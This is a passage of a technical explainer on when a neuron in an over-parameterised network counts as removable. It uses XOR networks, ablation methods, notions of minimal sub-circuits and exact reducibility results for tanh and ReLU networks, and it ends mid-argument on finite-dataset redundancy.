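# Minimal sub-circuits in over-parameterised neural networks, and when a neuron counts as unused

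## What does it mean for a small circuit to sit inside a larger network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable weights, and outputs a single number. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Designers fix the number of neurons before training, usually without knowing how many the task requires, and they tend to choose a large number. The trained network is therefore often over-parameterised, meaning it has more neurons or weights than are needed to compute the function it has learned.

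If a network has more parts than it needs, a smaller working network may lie inside it. Engineers look for one so they can delete the rest and save computation, which is called pruning. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, look for one because a small mechanism is easier to understand than a large one. Both groups need a criterion for calling a neuron unused. The obvious one, deleting the neuron and checking whether anything breaks, covers several criteria that can give different results for the same neuron.

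### Neurons, logits and the XOR problem

A hidden layer is a row of neurons between a network's inputs and its output. A hidden neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and then a = f(z).

A neuron outputs a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's are its incoming weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a nonlinear activation function. It then contributes v·a to the next layer, where v is its outgoing weight. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes three common choices of f. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The tanh function has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a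 stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

In a network that classifies inputs as 0 or 1, the output neuron adds its own bias to the contributions of the hidden neurons to produce the logit. A sigmoid turns the logit into a probability, and the usual rule is to output 1 when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the logit is above zero. The margin is the logit's distance from zero on a given input. A network with a margin of 10 can be damaged a good deal before its output flips, whereas almost any change might flip the output when the margin is 0.1.

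The standard small example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute it. Suppose a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b outputs 1 when its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it needs b ≤ 0 for the input (0, 0), w₁ + b > 0 for (1, 0), and w₂ + b > 0 for (0, 1). Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But the input (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0.

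Two hidden neurons are enough. One can compute OR (at least one input is 1), the other AND (both are), and XOR is OR without AND. With sigmoid neurons, one set of weights that works is

- h_OR = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
- h_AND = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)
- logit = 20·h_OR − 20·h_AND − 10

| Input | h_OR | h_AND | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
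| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |

The entries are rounded, since a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but the error in the logits is below 0.01.

### Sub-circuits and ablation

A sub-circuit, which much of the literature just calls a "circuit", is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that leads from inputs to outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) represents the whole network as a graph G and a sub-circuit as a subgraph C. It holds everything outside C at constant values, so that C computes its own function, which can be compared with the full network's. C keeps the weights it had in the trained network, so a small network trained separately on the same task is no evidence about what the large one contains.

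The values assigned to the parts outside C matter a great deal. Replacing a part's output to see what changes is called ablation, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several kinds. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference inputs. Resample ablation uses the value the part takes on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a neuron.

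Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on every input and has an outgoing weight of 3, and training has set the output bias 3 lower to compensate. The neuron carries no information about the input, but zero ablation shifts every logit by 3, so the neuron will look essential in a network with small margins. Mean ablation changes nothing. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* (Niels and Iván) makes the same point about groups of components whose output is constant: the sub-circuit that remains without them may score very badly under zero ablation and very well under resampling.

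The discrepancy appears in language models as well as toy cases. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates sub-circuits of language models by feeding the severed connections activity from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers switched to mean ablation on a code-documentation task, the sub-circuits from two models scored 0.00, while one from a third model still scored 0.92. A claim that a sub-circuit "works" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation rule.

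### Two standards of sameness

Saying that a circuit "works" also requires a standard of comparison. A lenient standard requires the same classifications on a list of inputs, while a strict one requires the same output on every possible input.

For XOR, checking all four entries in the list shows only how the network behaves on binary inputs, but the network accepts any real numbers. Jurafsky and Martin, following an earlier textbook, give a ReLU version of the XOR network whose output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with an outgoing weight of 3. It outputs exactly zero on all four binary inputs, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output on any of them. On the input (2, 1), however, the neuron outputs 1, and deleting it changes the network's output from 2 to −1. The neuron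 is therefore idle by the lenient standard but part of the function by the strict one.

Hadad and colleagues formalise a compromise between these. They draw a small region around each listed input and require the outputs of the sub-circuit and the full network to differ by no more than a tolerance δ everywhere in those regions. In the ReLU example, if each input may differ from its listed value by up to 0.05, the extra neuron's output near (1, 1) can reach 0.1 and its contribution 0.3, so a sub-circuit without it passes when δ is 0.3 but fails when δ is 0.2. Larger networks can't be checked by hand, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the sub-circuit at a shared input layer and use verification software to prove a bound on the gap between their outputs. In their experiments on image-recognition networks, sub-circuits found by the usual method of testing sampled inputs could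 stop agreeing with the full model under tiny perturbations.

The lenient standard can be reasonable if the task really has only four inputs, because what happens at (2, 1) may not matter. But the two standards test different things, and a result obtained under the lenient one does not establish anything about inputs off the list.

### Three ways of removing a neuron

Removal can also mean different things depending on what may change afterwards. In order of permissiveness, the rules are:

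1. **Bare removal.** Delete the neuron and change nothing else. For the network's output this is the same as zero ablation.
2. **Compensated removal.** Delete the neuron and adjust the remaining weights or biases by a formula, without retraining. Mean ablation amounts to a simple case: multiply the neuron's average output by its outgoing weight, and add the product to the next layer's bias.
3. **Removal followed by retraining.** Delete the neuron and let the training procedure move all the remaining weights again.

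A neuron that passes bare removal also passes compensated removal, with an adjustment of zero, but a neuron can pass compensated removal and fail bare removal. For example, suppose the OR neuron in the two-neuron XOR network, which has an outgoing weight of 20, is replaced with two OR neurons whose outgoing weights are 12 and 8. The network still computes exactly the same function. The two OR neurons are duplicated neurons, meaning that they compute the same function of the input. They split the computation, because each supplies part of a contribution that one could supply alone.

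Deleting the copy with weight 8 lowers the logit on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) from 10 to 2, so the network still classifies all four inputs correctly, though with a smaller margin. Deleting the copy with weight 12 instead lowers the logit on those two inputs to −2, and the network gets both wrong. The two neurons have identical incoming weights and respond identically to every input, but only the first passes bare removal, because it contributes less of the margin. Both pass if compensation is allowed, since raising the remaining copy's outgoing weight to 20 restores the original function on every possible input. *investigating basin volume with xor networks* reports the same effect in a small training experiment, where one neuron failed bare removal but passed once the experimenters doubled the weight on its remaining copy.

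Removing the AND neuron makes the network output 1 on (1, 1). Adjusting the remaining outgoing weights and the output bias cannot fix this, because both remaining neurons compute OR, and XOR cannot be computed from OR alone. Retraining can fix it by turning one of the OR copies into an AND neuron.

| Neuron deleted | Bare removal | Compensated removal (outgoing weights and output bias only) | Removal and retraining |
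|---|---|---|---|
| OR copy, weight 8 | passes, margin falls to 2 | passes | can pass |
| OR copy, weight 12 | fails on (0, 1) and (1, 0) | passes | can pass |
| AND | fails on (1, 1) | fails | can pass |

The last column has the same entry in every row, as it would for any XOR network with three hidden neurons. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, so whichever neuron is removed, the other two can still solve the task after retraining, provided training finds suitable weights. Success after retraining is therefore evidence that the task can be solved with the neurons left, but only weak evidence that the network already contained a smaller working circuit. Removing a neuron without retraining has the opposite defect. It can make a neuron look essential when the neuron only contributes part of a sum that its twin could supply alone.

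Whether a neuron counts as removable depends on both the removal rule and what must stay the same. Bare removal of the copy with weight 8 preserves every classification but changes the function, because the logits change. Anyone reporting that a neuron is removable therefore has to state both the rule and what it had to preserve.

### Deletion-minimal is weaker than smallest

A natural way to look for a small sub-circuit is to delete parts one at a time, keep each deletion that does no harm, and stop when every remaining part is indispensable. The resulting sub-circuit is deletion-minimal, meaning that it fails if any one part is removed, but it is not necessarily the smallest that can perform the task.

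Hadad and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy model that combines the outputs of six components by XOR. The first component outputs x₂, the second and third both output x₁, the fourth and fifth both output x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the whole model outputs x₂. The first three components alone also compute x₂, and deleting any one of them breaks the result, so the trio is deletion-minimal. But deleting the second and third together leaves the first, which still outputs x₂. Single deletions miss this because removing only one member of a cancelling pair leaves the other's x₁ in the output.

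Ruling out such pairs still does not guarantee the smallest sub-circuit. The second and fourth components also compute x₂ together, but neither does so alone, so nothing can be removed from that pair, even though it is twice the size of the first component. Hadad and colleagues call a sub-circuit like the trio locally minimal, one like the pair subset-minimal, and the first component alone cardinally minimal. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) introduced a still weaker grade, quasi-minimality, which requires only one indispensable part and allows any number of unnecessary ones. The weak grades are attractive because they can take fewer tests to reach. A search can find a quasi-minimal sub-circuit with a number of tests that grows like the logarithm of the network's size, whereas the procedure that guarantees deletion-minimality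 may need a number that grows with the square of that size.

The outcome also depends on what counts as one component. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one component does the whole task while two others always output −1 and +1. Deleting only one of the constants makes the sum wrong, so all three components look necessary. If we treat the two constants as a single component, it can be deleted because its output is always zero, although the model's computation has not changed.

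Searches on language models can also return sub-circuits that are larger than necessary. *Circuit Condensation* describes seven cases in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names and the sub-circuit was small enough for the researchers to test every subset. In five of the seven, a smaller subset still worked.

The smallest sub-circuit may be larger than the smallest network. In the earlier example, if the duplicated OR neurons split the weight of 20 evenly, 10 and 10, deleting either copy leaves the logit slightly below zero on (0, 1) and (1, 0). Under bare removal, all three neurons therefore have to stay, and the smallest working sub-circuit is the entire network. A two-neuron network can compute the same function, but it is not one of the sub-circuits because it needs an outgoing weight of 20, and no neuron in the trained network has one.

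### Why a missed duplicate matters

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how the language model GPT-2 small performs the two-names task, describes a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. An interpretability researcher who finds only one of them can isolate it and watch it reproduce the behaviour, but the explanation is incomplete because the model uses both.

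In GPT-2 small, researchers identified a group of attention heads, components that move information between words, that copy the correct name to the output. When they knocked out the whole group at once, the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

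## How often does a trained XOR network contain a smaller one?

XOR requires only two hidden neurons, but a trained network with three does not always contain a two-neuron circuit that works. In the study where a network was repaired by doubling one outgoing weight, a three-neuron network was also trained 20 times. In about 70% of the runs, a hidden neuron could then be deleted without changing any of the four classifications.

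### Training with two and three hidden neurons

The experimenters began with sigmoid networks that had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. They counted the inputs and output as neurons, so they called these five-neuron networks, and their "six-neuron" network has three hidden neurons.

The smaller network can compute XOR, but in training it repeatedly reached only 75% accuracy (three of the four inputs), even after the experimenters tuned the training settings. When they added a third hidden neuron, the first run reached 100%. The trained weights showed that two of the hidden neurons and the output neuron computed XOR by themselves. The experimenters deleted the other hidden neuron, and the network still classified every input correctly.

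To find out what the failures had in common, they trained the two-neuron network 100 times and plotted the final weights with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours close. The networks formed clusters, and those in the largest cluster had 75% accuracy. There, both hidden neurons and the output neuron acted as NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0. Two copies of NOR feeding another NOR compute OR, which differs from XOR only on (1, 1). The stuck networks had used both hidden neurons for the same gate, so they had none left to distinguish (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0).

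The networks with 100% accuracy all fell into one cluster. One hidden neuron computed NOR and the other NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. To produce XOR, the output neuron has to output 1 only when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. This is the negation of an implication gate, though the experimenters described it as an implication gate. Swapping the two hidden neurons would give an equally good network, but no swapped cluster appeared, probably because 100 runs produced too few successes.

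### What the 70% figure measures

A three-neuron network passed the test if, after one hidden neuron was deleted, the rest still acted as logic gates and gave the same four classifications. This is bare removal judged by the lenient standard. About 14 of the 20 networks passed. If we treat the runs as a random sample of what this training procedure produces, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 48% to 85%.

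The networks also had small margins. Their training loss was binary cross-entropy, which averages −ln(p) over the inputs, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. For a correctly classified input with margin m, −ln(p) equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A network that gives 50% for every input has a loss of 0.69, and the three-neuron networks generally finished between 0.3 and 0.6. When the average loss is 0.3, at least one input has a loss of 0.3 or more, so its margin is at most 1.05. At an average of 0.6, the smallest margin is at most 0.20. The experimenters did not know why the losses stayed so high, but suggested that the sigmoids had made the gradients very small or that their code had a bug.

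With margins this thin, deleting a neuron can flip an answer even if another neuron computes the same thing. At least one network, which the experimenters then repaired, failed the test for this reason. Two of its hidden neurons computed the same gate, and each supplied half of the total weight to the output.

### A split OR neuron in numbers

A small example reproduces the effect. Treat OR and AND as neurons that output exactly 0 or 1, and let

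logit = 2·OR − 4·AND − 1.5.

The logit is −1.5 on (0, 0), +0.5 on the mixed inputs and −3.5 on (1, 1), so the network computes XOR. If we replace the OR neuron with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 1, the logits stay the same until we delete one of the copies. A second version of the network has an output bias of −0.5 instead of −1.5.

| Input | Bias −1.5, both copies | Bias −1.5, one deleted | Bias −0.5, both copies | Bias −0.5, one deleted |
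|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | +0.5 | **−0.5** | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1) | −3.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

Deleting one OR copy makes the network misclassify both mixed inputs when the bias is −1.5, but does no harm when it is −0.5. The duplicated neurons and their weights are the same in both networks, but the margin on the mixed inputs is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Deleting a copy lowers the logit on those inputs by the copy's outgoing weight, here 1, so the copy passes bare removal only if its weight is smaller than the margin. The deletion can't cause errors on the other inputs, because it leaves the logit for (0, 0) unchanged and increases the margin on (1, 1).

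The two networks would look much alike during training, with cross-entropy losses of about 0.29 and 0.24. A lower loss would not necessarily help. Multiplying all the outgoing weights and the output bias by ten brings the loss close to zero, but it increases the margin and the contribution of each copy by the same factor, so the deletion test gives the same results.

Compensated removal changes the result. In the network with a bias of −1.5, even mean ablation, which leaves the other copy's weight alone, keeps the classifications correct. Each OR copy outputs 1 on three of the four inputs, so its average contribution is 0.75, and adding that to the bias gives −0.75. The logit on the mixed inputs is then 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, which is still correct because it is positive. Among the 20 trained networks, counting the one that the experimenters repaired would raise the total from about 14 to about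 15, and the other failures might include more cases like it.

### Three XOR circuits spliced into one network

The experimenters also trained three separate two-neuron XOR networks, copied their weights into one larger network and resumed training. The internal structure did not change. When they cut the three parts out and loaded them into small networks, each part still worked as an XOR gate.

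They ran this test only once, and it examined whether separate circuits of this kind survive further training. Weights that already give the right answers produce little error, so further training should change them little. The test doesn't show how often a large network with random initial weights develops such circuits.

The circuits were harder to find without knowing where they were. The experimenters computed how the activity of the nine neurons varied together across 16 binary inputs, hoping to see three groups, but saw no clear ones. Most of the variation lay along five independent directions, a result they could not interpret.

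### Other attempts to train the two-neuron network

Training with two hidden neurons is not always as difficult as the experiment might suggest. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) taught networks XOR hundreds of times using backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affects the error. Some networks had two hidden neurons, and others had one hidden neuron and direct connections from input to output. Only two runs failed, both with two hidden neurons. In cybertronai's *XOR*, a modern rerun of the two-neuron experiment, networks solved the problem from 25 of 30 random starts. The other five stayed at about 50% accuracy, not 75%.

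Initial weights may explain part of the difference. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, quotes figures from Hirose and colleagues in which every run failed when the initial weights lay within ±0.05, none failed at ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed at ±5. Bland could not reproduce an effect this strong. The experimenters who reported the 70% figure also suspected their choice of initial weights, because they had noticed that runs with similar starting points tended to end in similar places.

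None of these studies repeats the deletion test on three-neuron networks, and the experimenters never tried it on larger ones. Since training success varies so much with the set-up, the share of networks with a removable neuron could vary too.

### Why a spare neuron makes training easier

Arithmetic on the stuck network suggests one reason. Suppose it gives a probability of 0 on (0, 0) and 2/3 on each of the other three inputs. It is then wrong only on (1, 1), and its cross-entropy loss is 0.48. Under this loss, the error signal for an input is the network's probability minus the correct answer, which is −1/3 on each mixed input and +2/3 on (1, 1). These three signals sum to zero, so no adjustment that moves all three outputs together can reduce the loss. Both hidden neurons compute NOR and output roughly 0 on all three inputs, where a sigmoid is almost flat, so small changes to their incoming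 weights have almost no effect. If a third neuron responds differently to (1, 1) than to the mixed inputs, the signals it receives don't cancel, and training can use it to lower the answer for (1, 1).

Researchers have mapped such traps in the loss landscape, a surface whose height is the loss at each setting of the weights and biases. The two-neuron XOR network has nine of these parameters. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, measured the average squared error of a sigmoid network, so getting one input completely wrong adds 0.25 to the loss and getting two wrong adds 0.5. Near one solution they found broad plateaus and channels at about these heights, with steep slopes between them. One run dropped from 0.5 into a channel at 0.25 and stopped there, because a barrier separated it from the solution. Two other runs started close together, but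 only one succeeded.

In these runs, the researchers held seven parameters at their solved values and let only the other two move. A barrier in a two-dimensional slice need not block a network that can move in all nine dimensions, so Yang and colleagues also estimated how much of the whole parameter space lies at each loss value. In small networks, they found minor peaks at intermediate losses, which they link to plateaus that slow training. The peaks faded as they added hidden neurons, and they concluded that the extra dimensions let training go around the obstacles. The earlier experimenters had similarly guessed that the third neuron let the network "route around" ridges.

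The training speeds give mixed support. *Learning Internal Representations* reports tests by Yves Chauvin in which the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden neurons to about 120 with 32. But when Yang and colleagues compared two hidden neurons with 18, the larger network left the initial plateau no sooner and improved faster only afterwards. All the initial weights in this comparison lay between 0 and 0.1, so the hidden neurons started out nearly alike. In the two-neuron network, the loss began to fall only when the two neurons' outputs separated, after about 70,000 training steps. Extra neurons may help less when they all start out nearly alike.

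### Are the traps real local minima?

A local minimum is a point from which every small change in the weights increases the loss. At a saddle point the loss surface is also level, but the loss falls in at least one direction. Researchers have argued for decades about which of the two stops XOR networks from improving. *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* (Coetzee and Stonick, 1996) reports far more saddle points than local minima. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2019) used randomised downhill walks to explore the loss surface of the two-neuron network. Walks that started with small weights found four level points with the curvature of minima. Most walks first reached the point with the highest loss of the four, then moved to one of the other three and rarely left it.

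Bland's results suggest the opposite. With step-function neurons, the network's two hidden neurons and its output neuron can each compute 14 of the 16 possible gates on two inputs, which gives 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Bland started backpropagation from one example of each combination, and it failed from 85% of them. But from every point where it stopped, a computer search found a path to a solution along which the error never increased. The search moved in finite steps and could in principle have jumped over a narrow ridge, although Bland considered the steps small enough to rule this out. The 85% does not estimate how often ordinary training fails, because the neurons in the starting networks already computed definite gates.

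The dispute matters less for training than it seems, because a network can be stuck for any practical number of steps at a point that is not a minimum. The downhill paths that Bland found often began almost flat, whereas backpropagation follows the steepest slope, which on these plateaus mostly makes the existing weights larger.

Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct evidence about spare neurons in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*. They searched for all the minima of XOR networks with one to six tanh hidden neurons, adding a penalty on the squared size of every weight and bias. With a very weak penalty, some minima of the network with two hidden neurons did not fit all four inputs. With three or more hidden neurons, every minimum they plotted fit all four, though they left out the minimum where all weights are zero, which always fits badly. Spare neurons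 therefore made training more likely to end at a correct solution, even though the number of minima grew rapidly with the size of the network.

The penalty may be partly responsible, because it removes flat regions where weights grow without limit. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, had already found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden neurons. Adding a third hidden neuron therefore does not rule out failure, although it does make it less likely.

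### More neurons, more chances

Another explanation is that extra neurons give the network more chances to start with a suitable pair. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained 1,000 XOR networks with ReLU hidden neurons at each of five sizes. The table compares their results with a simple calculation that assumes the neurons form separate pairs, each pair succeeds independently 49.1% of the time, and the network succeeds if any pair does.

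| Hidden neurons | Networks that learned XOR | Predicted from independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 49.1% (by construction) |
| 4 | 78.3% | 74.1% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 96.6% |

The calculation is slightly too low at every larger size, as we might expect if neurons can also form useful combinations across pairs. It cannot show that the networks work this way, because all the neurons train together and affect one another's errors.

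Frankle and Carbin tested the idea by training networks with ten hidden neurons and then pruning them. They removed the two neurons with the smallest product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes, reset the others to their initial values and trained again, repeating this until two neurons remained. In 91.5% of 1,000 trials, both the original network and the final pair learned XOR. Pairs with fresh random weights learned XOR 49.1% of the time, so the surviving pairs had unusually good initial weights.

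The surviving pairs learned XOR after being reset and retrained, not with the weights they had in the trained ten-neuron network, so this does not replicate the 70% result.

### Does training leave the spare neuron idle?

If the extra neuron is useful only during learning, we might expect training to end with a two-neuron solution and a third neuron whose weights are all zero. Such a point exists. Mehta and colleagues show that adding a neuron with zero weights to a level point of a smaller network always gives a level point of the larger one, so the landscape of a large network contains those of smaller ones.

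For XOR, however, the two-neuron solution changes from a minimum to a saddle point when the network has extra hidden neurons. It has one downhill direction in a network with three hidden neurons and four in a network with six. Training can therefore reduce the penalised loss further by using the extra neurons. One possible reason is that splitting an outgoing weight between neurons reduces its contribution to the penalty. A single weight of 2 contributes 2² = 4, while two weights of 1 contribute only 2 in total, although the second neuron's incoming weights also add to the penalty.

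The number of disconnected neurons depends on the strength of the penalty. In networks with six hidden neurons, a penalty strength of 0.01 left two minima besides the all-zero one. One used all six neurons, and the other used exactly three, with zero weights on the rest. At a strength of 0.000001, every minimum used all six. If the sigmoid networks in the 20 runs behaved like those with a weak penalty, the neurons that the experimenters could delete still contributed to the output, but too little to change any of the four classifications.

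## When can a neuron be removed without changing the function?

The deletion test on the 20 trained XOR networks required only that the four classifications stay the same. The strict standard requires the same output for every possible input, so even a neuron with a very small effect counts as part of the function. For networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, mathematicians have known since 1992 exactly when a smaller network can meet this standard.

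### Sussmann's theorem

With one input and m hidden neurons, such a network computes

f(x) = v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + vₘ·tanh(wₘx + bₘ) + d,

where d is the output bias. Héctor Sussmann proved that a network with fewer hidden neurons can compute the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, uses a matching step for each condition that eliminates one neuron and leaves the function unchanged.

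| Condition | Step |
|---|---|
| Neuron i has zero outgoing weight | Delete i |
| Neuron i has zero incoming weight | Delete i and add vᵢ·tanh(bᵢ) to d |
| Neurons i and j have the same incoming weight and bias | Delete i and add vᵢ to vⱼ |
| Neurons i and j have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases | Delete i and subtract vᵢ from vⱼ |

With several inputs, the conditions apply to a neuron's whole list of incoming weights. A network that meets any of them is called reducible.

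Only the first step removes a neuron without changing any other parameters. A neuron with zero incoming weight outputs the same number on every input, so its contribution can be added to the output bias. The last step works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

One of two duplicated neurons can be removed by adding its outgoing weights to those of the other. Doubling the survivor's outgoing weight repaired one of the XOR networks, but only because the two copies had equal weights. With weights of 12 and 8, doubling would give 24 or 16, depending on which neuron was kept, instead of 20. The function also stays the same on all real inputs only if the two neurons' incoming weights and biases match exactly. Two neurons can compute the same gate on four binary inputs without matching in this way.

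The theorem also covers the sigmoid neurons used in the XOR experiment. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2 to turn any sigmoid network into a tanh network with the same number of neurons. The steps change only for opposite neurons. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), deleting one of them also requires adding its outgoing weight to the output bias. If a network has an OR neuron σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10) and a NOR neuron σ(−20x₁ − 20x₂ + 10), one of them can therefore be removed, just as one of two copies of OR can.

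The two-neuron XOR network with weights of 20 meets none of the conditions. Its OR and AND neurons have the same incoming weights, but their biases are −10 and −30. No network with a single sigmoid neuron computes the same function.

### Why there are no other cases

The steps in the table show that each condition is sufficient. To see why one of them must hold, suppose a tanh network f meets none of the conditions and a smaller network g computes the same function. We can assume g meets none of them either, since otherwise we could shrink it further. The difference f − g is zero everywhere, and because g has fewer neurons, at least one neuron in f has no equal or opposite partner in g. A weighted sum of tanh functions, no two of them equal or opposite, would therefore have to equal a constant.

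Such a sum cannot exist, because these functions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. One proof treats x as a complex number. After flipping signs so that every incoming weight is positive, tanh(wx + b) becomes infinite at certain points off the real line, the nearest of which are x = (−b ± iπ/2)/w. The neuron with the largest w has the points nearest the real line. Any other neuron with the same w has a different b, so it becomes infinite at different points. Near one of these points, one neuron's function grows without limit while all the others stay finite, so its coefficient in the sum must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms.

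### Compressing a network and finding its rank

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, combines the steps into an algorithm that finds a network with the fewest hidden neurons needed to compute exactly the same function. That number of neurons is the rank of the original network.

Consider a network with six tanh neurons and an output bias of 1:

| Neuron | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
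|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

The algorithm has three stages.

1. **Remove constant neurons.** F always outputs tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462, so it contributes 2.31. Adding this to the output bias gives 3.31.
2. **Merge equal and opposite neurons.** A and B are equal and C is their opposite, so they merge into one neuron with outgoing weight 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. D and E are opposites, and their merged weight is 2 − 2 = 0.
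3. **Remove merged neurons with zero outgoing weight.** This eliminates the neuron formed from D and E.

The remaining network computes f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + 3.31, so the rank is 1. At x = 0, both the original and the compressed network output about 4.07.

Deleting any one of the six neurons changes the function. The only group we can delete without changing it is D and E together, so the smallest sub-circuit that computes the function has four neurons, although a network with one neuron can compute the same function.

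The rank determines how many neurons can be removed, but not which ones. Any one of A, B and C could be kept, with an outgoing weight of 1 for A or B and −1 for C. The order of merging does not affect the final size because, as Bioli and colleagues explain, two irreducible networks that compute the same function must have the same number of neurons. They can differ only in the order of the neurons and in sign flips.

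The algorithm finds matching neurons by sorting them, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons.

### Proportional and opposite ReLU neurons

ReLU neurons can be redundant without having equal weights. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). If the incoming weights and bias of neuron i are λ times those of neuron j, we can delete i and add λvᵢ to vⱼ. For example,

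3·ReLU(2x + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) = 7·ReLU(x + 1).

The factor λ also has a geometric meaning. A ReLU neuron bends the network's function where it switches on. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the size of the bend is the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weight vector. When several neurons in a one-layer network switch at the same place, their bends add. Here both neurons switch at x = −1, and the total is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. Rescaling can make a ReLU neuron's outgoing weight as small as we like without changing the function, so that weight alone doesn't reliably measure the neuron's contribution.

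Opposite ReLU neurons are more complicated than opposite tanh neurons. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, replacing ReLU(−z) with ReLU(z) leaves a term −z. The output bias cannot absorb −z, which varies with the input.

The leftover terms from several neurons can cancel, however. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three neurons. Let

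- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 2
- z₂ = −x₁ − 1
- z₃ = −x₂ − 1

These always sum to −4, so the following two networks compute the same function:

- ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) − 6
- ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(−z₂) + ReLU(−z₃) − 10

On the input (0, 0), all three neurons in the upper network output zero and all three in the lower network are active, yet both networks output −6. Whether a neuron is active on an input can therefore depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network has.

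The same cancellation can make neurons redundant. Suppose a network contains all six neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 1. No two are positively proportional and none has zero weights. Yet ReLU(−zᵢ) = ReLU(zᵢ) − zᵢ for each i, so the six terms add up to

2·ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂) + 2·ReLU(z₃) + 4.

Three neurons are enough. Ramakrishnan proves that this identity is the only source of equivalence in one-layer ReLU networks apart from reordering, rescaling, zero-weight neurons and proportional neurons.

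### Exact removal on a finite dataset

In all these cases, one neuron's output is a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs plus a constant. We can then delete that neuron and keep the function exactly the same by adjusting the other neurons' outgoing weights and the output bias. The relation only has to hold on the inputs that matter. It rarely holds over all real numbers, but it can be unavoidable when there are only a few inputs.

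Suppose the dataset has n inputs and the network has m hidden neurons. Write down each neuron's outputs on the dataset as a list hⱼ of n numbers, and add one more list consisting entirely of ones. This gives m + 1 lists of length n. If m is at least n, there are more lists than entries in each list, so linear algebra guarantees numbers c₀, c₁, …, cₘ, not all zero, for which

c₁h₁ + … + cₘhₘ + c₀ = 0 on every input in the dataset.

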